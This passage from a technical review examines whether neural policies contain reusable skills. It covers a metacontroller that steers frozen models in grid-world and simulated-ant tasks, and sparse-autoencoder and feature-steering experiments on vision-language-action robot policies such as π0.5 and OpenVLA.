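The first world is a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, placed at random in each episode. A task is a list of colours that the agent must step on in order, and stepping on any other colour ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair is one subgoal, labelled A, B, C or D.

In the second world, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant moves over a 4 × 4 grid with one wall and four coloured cells. Each colour is a subgoal. The policy outputs torques for eight joints at each of up to 500 steps.

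Observations in both worlds show where the agent, the colours and the walls are, but not which colour comes next. The recordings have no rewards or subgoal labels either. To predict actions well, a model therefore has to infer the subgoal from how the agent has moved so far.

Each world has 16 training tasks of three subgoals, such as A-C-B. The test tasks are longer (A-B-C-D-A-B in the grid, and all four colours in a fixed order for the ant) and use only transitions that never appear in training. In the training tasks, for example, only C or D ever follows A. A model that could only replay sequences from training would fail at the first change of subgoal.

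The base models are small. The grid model is usually a transformer with six layers, and the ant model is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network, with eight. Both have a residual stream of 256 numbers. Training minimises

−log *p*(next action | history) − *λ* log *p*(next observation | history)

so the models learn to predict what they will observe as well as what to do. In the grid, some models with a very low *λ* never developed a usable representation of the subgoals, although Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is peculiar to their environment.

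### Reading the subgoal

Linear probes on the grid transformer identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Guessing among four subgoals would give about 25%.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because an agent heading for a red cell may start with the same moves as one heading for a green cell, and no model can distinguish them until their paths diverge. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as an episode went on and the agent's moves gave more evidence.

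The subgoal remained readable in the later layers, but in models trained for more than 100,000 steps, accuracy fell at layer 6, the last layer. This may be because the end of the network needs only the next move, which many subgoals share.

### Setting the subgoal

To change the subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues inserted a controller between two layers. It multiplies the residual stream *e* by a matrix *U* and adds the result back:

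*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

Each subgoal has its own matrix. During training, the base model's weights stayed frozen, and the true label determined which matrix was active at each step. Training adjusted that matrix so that the base model predicted the recorded actions better. In the grid, each matrix had rank 16, so it responds to at most 16 directions in the residual stream and has 8,192 parameters instead of 65,536. The ant's controllers had no rank limit.

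A small example shows why the controller multiplies the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. Suppose the residual stream has three components: the direction of the red cell, the direction of the blue cell and the agent's heading, with 1 for right and −1 for left. The agent is heading right towards red, and blue is on the left, so *e* = (1, −1, 1). Let the "go to blue" matrix have zeros everywhere except in its third row, which is (0, 1, −1). Then

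*Ue* = (0, 0, −1 − 1) = (0, 0, −2)  and  *e* + *Ue* = (1, −1, −1)

and the agent turns left. If blue were on the right, *e* would be (1, 1, 1), *Ue* would be zero and the agent would keep going right, which is correct. Adding the fixed vector (0, 0, −2) would turn it the wrong way. The matrix contributes only the choice of blue. The base model has to work out where blue is and how to get there.

Kobayashi and colleagues then ran the base models on the test tasks, again using the true labels to switch the controllers on in the right order. With a controller near the middle of the network, the agents completed the longer, recombined sequences at a high rate, with no retraining of the base model. Controllers near the start or end did worse.

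The best layer for reading a subgoal may therefore differ from the best layer for setting it. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that the network turns a subgoal into individual actions over several layers. A probe near the end can still detect the subgoal, but a controller there has too few layers after it to work out the corresponding moves. A controller near the start may lack information it needs. In the example, the matrix can use the direction of blue only if earlier layers have already computed it. Later layers may also recompute the original subgoal from the history, as may have happened with task progress in π0.5.

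### The metacontroller

These controllers needed labels, both to learn and to know when to switch. The metacontroller, a second network attached to the frozen base model, has to manage without them. At each step of a recording it works as follows:

1. An encoder proposes a code, *z̃*ₜ, consisting of eight numbers. It draws them from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the base model's activations over the entire recording.
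2. A switching unit outputs a number *β*ₜ between 0 and 1, based on the current activation, a summary of earlier ones and the previous code.
3. A gate combines the proposal with the previous code: *z*ₜ = *β*ₜ*z̃*ₜ + (1 − *β*ₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁.
4. A decoder turns *z*ₜ into a matrix *U*ₜ, which edits the middle of the base model as before.

The encoder uses future steps because the agent's first few moves often don't reveal where it is going. The switching unit uses only past steps, so it can also run while the agent is acting.

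Most of these parts have counterparts in option theory:

| Part of an option-based policy | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| The running option | the code *z*ₜ |
| Internal policy *π* | the frozen base model, edited by *U*ₜ |
| Termination condition *β* | the switching unit |
| Policy over options *μ* | the encoder during training, later a policy that chooses codes |
| Initiation set *I* | none, so any code may start anywhere |

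Because the switching unit receives the previous code, it can end different skills under different conditions, unlike LOKI's termination classifier.

Here is the gate over five steps, for one of the code's eight numbers. Suppose a value near 1 means "go to red" and a value near −1 means "go to blue":

| Step | Proposal *z̃*ₜ | Gate *β*ₜ | Code *z*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
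| 3 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.97 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.91 |

At step 2 the calculation is 0.02 × (−0.30) + 0.98 × 1.00 = 0.97, so the proposal barely changes the code. At step 4 the gate opens and the new proposal replaces the old code almost completely. If *β* were 0.5 throughout, the code would go from 1.00 to 0.35, 0.58, −0.21 and 0.09, and no skill would last longer than a step.

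### Why the gate stays closed

The metacontroller learns by minimising

Σₜ [ −ln *p*(*a*ₜ | history, codes) + *α* · KL(proposal distribution ‖ standard normal) ]

The first term rewards codes that help the base model predict the recorded actions. The second penalizes the information in the code, with a weight *α* that the designer chooses. Without this penalty, an encoder with access to the whole recording could use the code to pass on the details of every action.

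For a single number with mean *m* and variance *v*, the KL term is ½(*m*² + *v* − 1 − ln *v*). The term is zero for a proposal with mean 0 and variance 1, which carries no information about the recording, and about 3.8 for a precise proposal with mean 2 and variance 0.01.

The formula applies at every step, whether or not the gate is open. When the gate is closed, the encoder can make uninformative proposals without penalty, because the gate blocks them. On a 60-step trajectory with four skills, precise proposals at four steps would incur a penalty of about 15, compared with about 229 for precise proposals at every step. The loss therefore favours few switches, even though it has no term that counts them. CompILE, by contrast, needs a prior on segment length.

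### Do the switches match the subgoals?

After training, the gate was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect", but they support this with a plot of three example trajectories for each world rather than a boundary score over a test set.

A switching unit could also find all of the ant's subgoal boundaries just by detecting arrivals at new colours. Entering a coloured cell out of order ends the episode, so in a successful recording every arrival at a new colour completes a subgoal. The grid is a harder test because each subgoal there is a pair of colours, so the gate has to stay closed at the first colour and open at the second.

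To test whether the codes have the right effects, Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant run with randomly drawn codes and noted which code was active when it reached each colour. They then inserted those codes into other episodes. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30, sometimes while the ant was heading elsewhere, raised the rate of reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%. In another test, the ant had to go directly from one colour to another that had never followed it in training, and the matching code raised success from 10% to 24%.

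The codes therefore had some effect in new layouts and at new times. But even with the right code, the ant missed the target in about two thirds of attempts in the first test and three quarters in the second. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that their way of collecting codes is noisy, since the ant can wander onto a colour by chance. They compare the codes with no intervention, so a run with codes for the wrong colours would be a useful further control.

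### Frozen and co-trained base models

Kobayashi and colleagues then repeated the training without freezing the base model, so that it and the metacontroller could adapt to each other. The segmentation no longer reflected the subgoals. For most values of *α*, the gate opened only once, at the start of the recording.

A likely reason is that one code per task takes fewer bits than one per subgoal. Naming one of the 16 training tasks takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while naming three subgoals separately, each from a list of four, takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits. (The comparison is approximate because the real codes are continuous.) A base model whose weights can change may learn to expand one code into a complete three-part plan. That solution predicts the recordings well, but it has no code for a test task that puts the subgoals in a new order.

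The two versions also produced different rate-distortion curves. The rate is the KL term, which measures how much information the codes carry, and the distortion is the error in predicting actions. Training with a particular *α* picks the solution with the lowest value of distortion + *α* × rate. Suppose a metacontroller has three solutions available:

| Solution | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
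| One switch at the start | 4 | 10 |
| A switch at each subgoal | 5 | 6 |
| Many extra switches | 15 | 5.5 |

With *α* = 0.5, the totals are 12, 8.5 and 13, so switching at each subgoal has the lowest total. The same is true for every *α* between 0.05 and 4, because a little extra information improves prediction a lot and any further information barely improves it. If the trade-off were gradual, each value of *α* would give a slightly different solution and none would stand out.

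With the frozen base model, the measured curves had a jump of this kind in both worlds, and the solutions just past the jump switched at the subgoals. With co-training, that structure was missing. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining gave the base model an internal representation aligned with the subgoals. For each world, they based the curves on one randomly chosen base model, with ten training runs at each *α*, and judged by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals.

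### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The codes also let the agent learn the test tasks from reward, which comes only when it completes the entire sequence. In what Kobayashi and colleagues call internal RL, the encoder is replaced by a new policy that can't look ahead and that chooses a code instead of a motor command. The frozen base model acts under that code until *β* passes a threshold, and then the policy chooses again.

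The main comparison was with an adapted version of GRPO, an algorithm for fine-tuning language models that compares each attempt's reward with the batch average. Internal RL used the same update rule, but its policy chose codes instead of individual actions. When the pretrained model sampled individual actions, its chance of completing a test task was about one in a million, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. If random codes led to the grid's four subgoals with equal probability, a sequence of six would be correct once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average.

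Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, while every alternative failed to learn within a million episodes. (Kobayashi and colleagues divide the ant's scores by 0.7, because their expert completed the test task only 70% of the time.) The alternatives differed in how they failed:

- A metacontroller whose gate was always open often succeeded at the start but didn't improve. It chose a new code at every step, so the single reward at the end gave little indication of which choices had mattered.
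- Codes from the co-trained model stayed close to zero success, as one would expect if each code stood for a complete training task.
- CompILE also stayed close to zero. However, Kobayashi and colleagues had rebuilt it inside their own architecture, where it read the raw observations instead of the base model's activations. The result doesn't separate the effect of its segmentation method from the effect of its inputs.

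The open-gate result shows that the timing of the switches helps the policy learn, as well as helping to describe its behavior. An ant that samples torques directly makes up to 500 × 8 = 4,000 random choices per episode. If it instead chooses four codes of eight numbers each, it makes only 32, which makes it much easier to attribute the reward to particular choices.

For each method, Kobayashi and colleagues chose the settings, including *α*, that gave the best results in reinforcement learning. This weakens the claim that their method discovers skills without supervision. Although the metacontroller received no subgoal labels, reward on the test task helped select the version they reported.

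### Did the controller find the skills or add them?

A trained controller can make a network do something that it doesn't do by itself. The matrices *U* might produce the right movements by pushing the base model into unusual activations, in which case the controller would contain the skills and the unedited model would choose its actions in another way.

Training can create codes that have specific effects. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) added a set of 32 codes to the residual stream of language models and trained the codes and models together. Each code influenced four consecutive tokens. The codes came to handle different parts of six-digit arithmetic, and removing particular codes harmed particular subtasks. The paper describes the abstraction as "baked in during training", not recovered from a finished model. A code with a clear role and a causal effect is therefore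 not enough to show that the original network had the skill.

Kobayashi and colleagues have a better case for discovery, because their base model was frozen. A "go to blue" matrix doesn't contain a method of walking, so the coordination of eight joints over many steps has to come largely from the base model, as does the route to a cell whose position changes in every episode. In the grid, controllers also generalised better when the base model had trained for longer, which would be surprising if the controllers supplied the skills by themselves.

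In the grid, comparing the frozen base model with the co-trained one doesn't separate the effect of freezing from that of pretraining, because the co-trained model started from random weights. In the ant world, the co-trained model started from the pretrained weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of freezing. The subgoals still disappeared, so pretraining isn't enough to preserve them if the weights can change afterwards.

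But freezing the network limits which solutions are possible. A frozen network may be unable to carry out a three-part plan from one code, in which case the metacontroller has to switch codes partway through. The switch points could therefore partly reflect what a linear edit to a fixed network can achieve, as well as how the network represents subgoals.

A frozen base model that had never learned about the subgoals would be an informative control. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) shows why such a control matters. It extracts discrete states from the activations of transformers that predict sequences from hidden Markov models, where the correct answer is known. In the easiest setting, an untrained transformer gave nearly the same transitions between states as a trained one. The trained network did clearly better only when the hidden states were harder to infer. Kobayashi and colleagues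 partly address this by comparing shorter and longer pretraining, but they do so for the labelled controllers, not for the metacontroller's switches.

The experiments give good evidence that the base model can reach a chosen colour and that a small edit is sufficient, at least some of the time, to trigger this ability. They don't establish that the unedited model selects its actions through the same internal quantity. One could test this by taking two recordings with the same layout and position but different subgoals, copying the middle-layer activation from one into the other, and checking whether the next moves follow the copied subgoal. This test would use no trained controller, so it couldn't add a skill the model lacks.

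Another test would be to remove the subgoal information from the model and see whether its actions no longer lead toward the subgoal. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) reports a test of this kind in a larger robot policy, with the removal of random directions as a control.

### From coloured cells to robot skills

Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks from subgoals, so a correct segmentation existed before training began. Each subgoal was also a location, such as a blue cell that an ant walks to, and reaching it can serve as both the purpose of the skill and the test for ending it. Grasping, by contrast, involves contact, and people may reasonably disagree about when a grasp starts. The method has not been tested on a task in which the right number of skills is unclear.

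The demonstrations were also unusually clean. The base models tolerated random actions in their training data, but the metacontroller became worse at finding the subgoals as the demonstrations became noisier. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore removed the random variation from the expert's actions before training the metacontroller. Recordings of a person steering a robot arm contain hesitations and corrections that are harder to remove.

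All the experiments ran in simulation, with observations that listed positions directly instead of camera images. The base models had four to eight layers and had memory of the whole episode, whereas π0.5 has little memory of earlier steps. The metacontroller's switching unit could add some memory to a policy like π0.5, but the base model would have less information for inferring a subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues say their method's advantage over standard reinforcement learning "must still be taken with care" for these reasons, and name larger models and tasks as the next step.

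Independent confirmation is still at an early stage. *metacontroller* (lucidrains, 2025), an open-source reimplementation, reached an initial working state on BabyAI, a different grid world, according to its documentation. Its version of the coloured-cell world was still in progress in early 2026, and the documentation includes no success rates or comparisons of switches with true subgoals.

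## Skill features inside vision-language-action models

Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks from subgoals, so they knew which ones to look for. Nobody has a list of subgoals for a VLA trained on recordings of people operating robots. Researchers can choose a property, such as speed, and search the activations for it, or they can use an algorithm to find recurring patterns and then work out what each one does. They call such a pattern, usually a direction in activation space, a feature. Steering means changing a feature's strength while the robot runs.

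### Steering properties chosen in advance

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for features in the neurons of a VLA's transformer layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They compared these vectors with the model's vectors for words, and grouped neurons whose nearest words had similar meanings, such as "fast" or "up". Setting the activations of a group while the policy ran changed the speed or height of the robot's movements.

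Speed and height are not skills, because a robot can reach quickly or carry quickly. The method may also depend on the policy. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried it on a real arm controlled by π0.5, using neurons associated with words for red and yellow. The arm did not consistently move towards chips of the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

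Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start with linear probes, which they call observers. A controller then makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the probe's reading to a target value. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on task progress. On a real robot, the controller changed π0.5's grasp and which object it chose. Each probe needs labelled examples, so the method can't find a skill that nobody has labelled.

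### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels. It relies on the idea that a network can represent more properties than its residual stream has components, provided that only a few are present at once. The directions for different properties then overlap, and the SAE tries to separate them. It processes an activation vector *h* in three steps:

1. **Encode.** A matrix turns *h* into one score for each feature in a dictionary.
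2. **Keep the *k* largest.** All other scores become zero.
3. **Decode.** Each remaining score *z*ᵢ multiplies its feature's vector *d*ᵢ, and the sum is the reconstruction *ĥ* = Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts the encoder and the feature vectors to minimise ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². An extra term revives "dead" features that have stopped firing.

Suppose the residual stream has only two components and the dictionary has three feature vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with *k* = 1. If the encoder takes the dot product of *h* = (1.2, 1.7) with each vector, the scores are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. The SAE keeps only the third feature, so the reconstruction is 2.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.25, 1.66), which is close to *h*.

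In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) keep 100 of 2,048 features at each layer they study in π0.5's backbone, and 64 of 1,024 in its action expert. They stress that training does not guarantee that a feature will match a single human concept.

### Naming a feature by when it fires

In a language model, researchers can name a feature from the texts that activate it or from the words it makes more likely. Jin and colleagues explain that this is harder in a VLA because the model outputs motor values instead of words, and an outcome such as "the block is in the tray" takes many correct steps. Researchers therefore compare a feature's activation with a video of the rollout. If a feature fired from step 25 to step 31 of the block-and-tray trajectory, they would probably call it "grasp".

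Swann and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if its timing consistently matches an event or something visible in the scene. By this standard, 95 of the 120 features they sampled from π0.5 and OpenVLA were interpretable. But a feature that fires throughout every recording of a particular desk also meets the standard, even though it provides little information about skills.

### General and memorised features

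To separate reusable features from those tied to particular demonstrations, Swann and colleagues compute four statistics:

- episode coverage, the share of episodes in which the feature fires at all;
- onset count, how many times it switches on in an episode where it fires;
- relative run length, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode;
- activation magnitude, its average peak.

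They labelled 30 features by hand, half general and half memorised, and fitted a classifier to the statistics. For LIBERO, it estimates the probability that a feature is general as

*P* = *σ*(−4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × magnitude − 0.36 × run length)

where *σ* converts any number to a probability. Suppose a feature fires at every grasp and release in recordings like the block-and-tray one. It has full coverage, two onsets per episode and a run length of about 0.11. With a magnitude of 0.2, its probability is 0.81. A feature that stays on throughout just one of the 1,693 LIBERO episodes scores 0.07.

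The classifier labelled nearly all features as memorised:

| Policy and training data | Backbone features | General |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 0.4% |

The classifier probably undercounts general features. A feature that fired once in every episode, as a "carry" feature would in the block-and-tray task, would score only 0.39 with the same magnitude and run length. Swann and colleagues found a real example that fires near the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, apparently when the robot is in its home position. The classifier labels it memorised because it fires only once per episode. In DROID, the classifier also mislabels a feature that responds to grasping many kinds of lids, because few recordings involve lids.

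DROID contains recordings from many real environments. The sample that Swann and colleagues analysed has 1,545 different tasks, compared with 40 in LIBERO, and they conclude that larger and more varied data produce more general features. That is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for each dataset, which may account for some of the difference between 2.6% and 10.8%. The once-per-episode feature that scores 0.39 under the LIBERO classifier would score 0.78 under the DROID one.

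Comparisons within DROID avoid this problem, but the effects are small. The median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 fine-tuning steps to 0.179 after 60,000. It was 0.206 in a model trained with knowledge insulation, which protects the backbone from changes caused by training the action expert. Swann and colleagues call these shifts subtle and say a more rigorous evaluation is needed. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics, plus three others, to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future images.

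### Features for grasping and carrying

Several of the general features have recognisable timing. Swann and colleagues highlight four from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, each of which fires in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes:

| Feature | When it fires | Nearest part of the block-and-tray task |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | the hand is above the object, before a grasp | end of reach |
| 1129 | the robot picks up or puts down an object | grasp and release |
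| 1902 | the robot carries an object, more strongly near the goal | carry |
| 445 | the hand approaches the final goal | end of carry |

Feature 1129 fires twice when the robot moves one object and four times when it moves two. But it can't select the grasp option by itself, because it also fires during placement, when the fingers have to open instead of close. It could mark contact with an object, or a moment when the fingers are about to move.

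To test whether features affect behaviour, Swann and colleagues added a feature's vector to the residual stream from the tenth step of a rollout to the end. With feature 128, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. With feature 1902, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. Each feature had its effect in three tasks. The robot moved to different objects and goals, so adding the vector did not just replay one recorded movement.

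These results are stronger evidence than matching timing, but they come from trajectory plots and videos of a few tasks, with no success rate reported. The label "pre-grasp alignment" for feature 128 is also loose enough to seem consistent with different results. Strengthening the feature made the robot hover, as if the feature meant "stay in position". But an early grasp would have seemed to fit the label too, because the feature might have signalled that the hand was in position. A firmer test would involve stating the expected movement in advance and comparing the feature's effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

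Swann and colleagues also found that many features with clear timing had weak or unpredictable effects when steered. A feature can reliably activate during grasping without helping to cause it, or later layers may compensate for the change.

### Finding events in the motion first

Jin and colleagues first find events in the robot's movement without using the SAE, and only then look for features that change at those events. This avoids inspecting thousands of features by hand.

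Their method first picks keyframes, which are the fewest points on the hand's path that can be joined by straight lines without straying far from it. Suppose the hand in the block-and-tray task moves straight to the block, stops, moves straight to the tray and stops again. The keyframes would be near steps 24, 31 and 54, where the options change. If the hand instead lifted the block and then moved sideways, there would be another keyframe in the middle of the carry option. A block that slipped without affecting the hand's path would not add a keyframe.

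The method then groups similar keyframes from different rollouts of a task, using the camera images, the hand's position, the gripper and the time elapsed. It keeps a group, called an event cluster, if the group appears in at least half of the rollouts. A vision-language model gives some clusters names such as "release", but the method doesn't use these names to choose features.

Jin and colleagues compare three ways of ranking features:

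- The event-aligned ranking looks at the five steps before and after each keyframe. It favours features that switch on, switch off or briefly spike there.
- The window-mean ranking favours features with high average activation in the same window.
- The task-mean ranking favours features with high average activation over whole rollouts.

A feature with a constant activation of 5 has an event-aligned score of zero, though it may come first in the other two rankings. The event-aligned score also averages over all event clusters in a set of tasks, so it favours features that respond to many kinds of event, and a feature that responded only to grasping could rank low.

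### Switching features off

To test a feature, Jin and colleagues multiply its activation by a number *α* and leave everything else in the residual stream alone:

*h*′ = *h* + (*α* − 1) · *z*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ

With *α* = 0 the feature is off, with *α* = 1 nothing changes, and with *α* = 1.5 the feature is half as strong again. They switched off the top features of each ranking, one at a time, for entire rollouts on the four LIBERO task sets. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features that none of the rankings had selected. The table gives the average success rates:

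| Where the feature is | No change | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned features mattered much more than features that were simply very active. Three of the five caused nearly all of the drop. Selecting features by their timing therefore helped find ones the policy needs.

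In π0.5's backbone, no single feature mattered much at any of the layers tested. But switching off 16 random features together at layer 0 cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%, so the information may be spread over several features. The same experiment at layer 16 had almost no effect. Each layer of the action expert reads from a particular depth of the backbone, so an edit that late reaches few of them.

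Switching off almost any highly ranked feature in the action expert made the policy fail, and the event-aligned ranking had no advantage over the others. In one example, the arm became unstable and the robot ran out of time. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the policy lost a grasping skill or lost control more generally.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether SAE features are a better choice than other directions. At layer 17 of the expert, they weakened one SAE feature per task to 60% of its strength and made equally large changes along other directions. Weakening the SAE feature reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%, only slightly more than changing a direction from principal component analysis, which reduced it to 79.5%. A direction picked from a random set reduced it to 89.0%. In OpenVLA, where the change was also milder than switching the feature off, none of the directions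 had a clear effect.

The dictionary varies from one training run to the next. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with different random seeds on the same activations, any two SAEs shared at most two of their top five event-aligned features. Switching off the top features in the expert still caused large drops in performance every time. Each dictionary captured something important to the policy, but the SAEs split it into different features, much as options can differ when they are fitted repeatedly to the same demonstrations.

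### One event or all of them

Jin and colleagues tested whether a feature for one event matters most in tasks that contain the event. They took 30 event clusters from LIBERO's long tasks, found the highest-scoring feature for each, and suppressed it in the task the cluster came from and in a different task. Success rates fell by similar amounts in both. In OpenVLA, with the features switched off completely, they fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original tasks and 17.3 on the others. In π0.5's action expert, with the features weakened to 70%, they fell by 24.0 points on the original tasks and 26.9 on the others.

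If a feature belonged to a skill for closing a microwave door, suppressing it should hurt performance much more on tasks involving the microwave than on tasks that only require moving a mug. The nearly equal drops are evidence against such specific skills, at least for most of these features. A general grasping feature could still produce these drops, because most of the tasks involve picking something up, and so could a feature that helps keep the arm steady throughout. Tasks without a grasp, such as pushing a drawer shut, would help distinguish these explanations.

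Another way to separate them is to switch off a feature for only part of the rollout. Jin and colleagues did this at layer 17 of the expert, using starting positions from which the unmodified policy succeeded every time. The average success rate was 16.7% with the feature off throughout, 71.1% with it off for 30 steps just before the expected end, and 58.3% with it off for an earlier 30-step period when it was especially active. Switching off a random feature for the final 30 steps left success at 91.7%. Timing evidently matters, but the experiment doesn't compare periods inside and outside a particular skill.

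A policy may not depend on the features that are easy to name. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) chose features in π0.5 that were more active in tasks involving a given concept, such as an object or an action. Switching these off left success on LIBERO-Object at 93%. Switching off features chosen for tracking the motor commands lowered success by 14 points.

### Adjusting a movement without starting it

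Success rates also miss changes in how the robot moves. Jin and colleagues measured how high the robot lifted a bowl while they strengthened features in π0.5's action expert. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and it still completed all 30 trials. That feature came from the random comparison group, so the rankings had failed to identify a feature useful for controlling lift height.

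Strengthening another feature had a smaller effect on lifting, about 0.9 centimetres, but switching it off made every trial fail. To test whether the feature could start the movement, Jin and colleagues replaced the instruction with one unrelated to moving objects. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 trials, so the scene alone sometimes prompted the task. Strengthening the feature under the new instruction didn't raise the bowl any higher.

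The edit itself partly explains this negative result. Multiplying an activation of zero by 1.5 leaves it at zero, so the edit can't introduce a feature that is absent. Swann and colleagues add the vector whether or not the feature is active, which makes their method a better test of sufficiency. Switching features off tests necessity. Neither set of experiments establishes both sufficiency and necessity for the same grasping feature.

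### Accurate reconstructions that break the policy

An SAE can reproduce activations very accurately and still lose what the policy needs. Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the policy ran:

| Where the reconstruction is | Variance explained | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
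| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 0.963 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 0.984 | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The most accurate reconstruction in the table left OpenVLA unable to complete any task. The two-component example from earlier shows how this can happen. The SAE replaced (1.2, 1.7) with about (1.25, 1.66), which preserves 99.9% of its squared length. Suppose a later layer computes −0.8 times the first component plus 0.6 times the second, and the robot closes its fingers when the result is above zero. The original activation gives 0.06, but the reconstruction gives exactly 0 because (−0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to the only feature the SAE kept, so the robot doesn't close its fingers.

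Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to the way it produces actions, which is to write each one as seven tokens that each select one of 256 ranges of motor values. A small error can change which range the policy selects, and the errors build up over time. When the policy failed, the robot typically stopped moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept choosing almost no movement. π0.5 outputs continuous values, which tolerate small errors better. Grant and colleagues also found that reconstructions stopped OpenVLA from working at every layer they tested except the last. SAE interventions worked in a version that outputs continuous actions, with 99.2% success.

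Averaging can cause a different kind of loss. π0.5's action expert has a separate activation vector for each of the 50 actions in its chunk. Grant and colleagues trained one type of SAE on these vectors individually and another on their average. With the second type, they wrote the reconstructed average back to all 50 positions. They repeated the experiment in other policies, with these average success rates:

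| Policy | No SAE | Individual vectors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, replacing the activations at different positions with their average worked poorly, even though the SAE's *R*² was above 0.95. Suppose one position has an activation of 1, meaning "move down", and a later one has 3, meaning "close the fingers". An SAE can reproduce their average of 2 perfectly, but both positions then receive 2, and the policy loses the information about which movement belongs where.

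The other policies show that averaging isn't always harmful. The effect also depends on how the reconstruction is written back. When Grant and colleagues wrote it back as a residual, keeping the part of the original activations that the SAE misses, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA.

This matters for the grasp and carry features because Swann and colleagues averaged over all tokens at each time step before training their SAEs. At layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, where those features come from, Grant and colleagues found that replacing the activations with a reconstructed average reduced success on LIBERO-Object to zero. The steering experiments are still valid because they add a vector to the activation without replacing it. But a dictionary trained on averages omits differences between tokens that the policy needs to act.

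Skills last for many steps, which is a reason to train features that change slowly. Grant and colleagues tried this by rewarding an SAE for giving neighbouring time steps similar codes, but π0.5's success rate fell from 81.3% to 71.5%. The codes became almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 instead of 0.86, and the features lost information about the phase of the task, which a skill code has to preserve. They tested only one strength for this reward, so a weaker one might work better.

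### What a grasping feature lacks

A feature provides one number at each step. The timing of its activation alone does not establish an initiation set, an internal policy or a termination condition, which together define an option.

The carry feature shows why the initiation set needs its own test. In the block-and-tray task, carry may start only when the fingers hold the block. When Swann and colleagues added feature 1902, the robot went to the goal with an empty hand. The feature's effect evidently doesn't depend on whether the robot holds anything. Another part of the network may normally enforce that condition by controlling when the feature becomes active, in which case adding the vector bypassed it.

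A feature vector doesn't contain an internal policy either. It has no instructions for moving the hand to a block on the left or closing the fingers around a thin plate. At most, it selects a movement that the rest of the network computes from the images. To show that this movement is grasping, researchers would have to activate the feature with objects in many positions and find that the hand adapts to the object's current position each time. Separate experiments by Grant and colleagues, which transplant whole activations between tasks, suggest that π0.5 often returns to recorded positions instead.

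The termination condition is the least tested part. Swann and colleagues kept adding the vector until the end of the rollout, so the robot had no chance to end the behaviour normally. The robot could have hovered because the vector kept it from finishing a reach. Removing the vector after a few seconds would show whether the robot then grasps the object.

A missed grasp would test the ending more directly. If the fingers close on nothing, a feature for the grasp option should stay active, or become active again, while the robot retries, whereas a feature that only detects closing fingers would switch off as usual. The 250 failed episodes in the DROID sample that Swann and colleagues analysed may include suitable cases, but they don't report this comparison. A feature that passed this test would still need an intervention to show that its switching off makes the policy move on to carrying.

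## Whether a policy's skills can be moved and recombined

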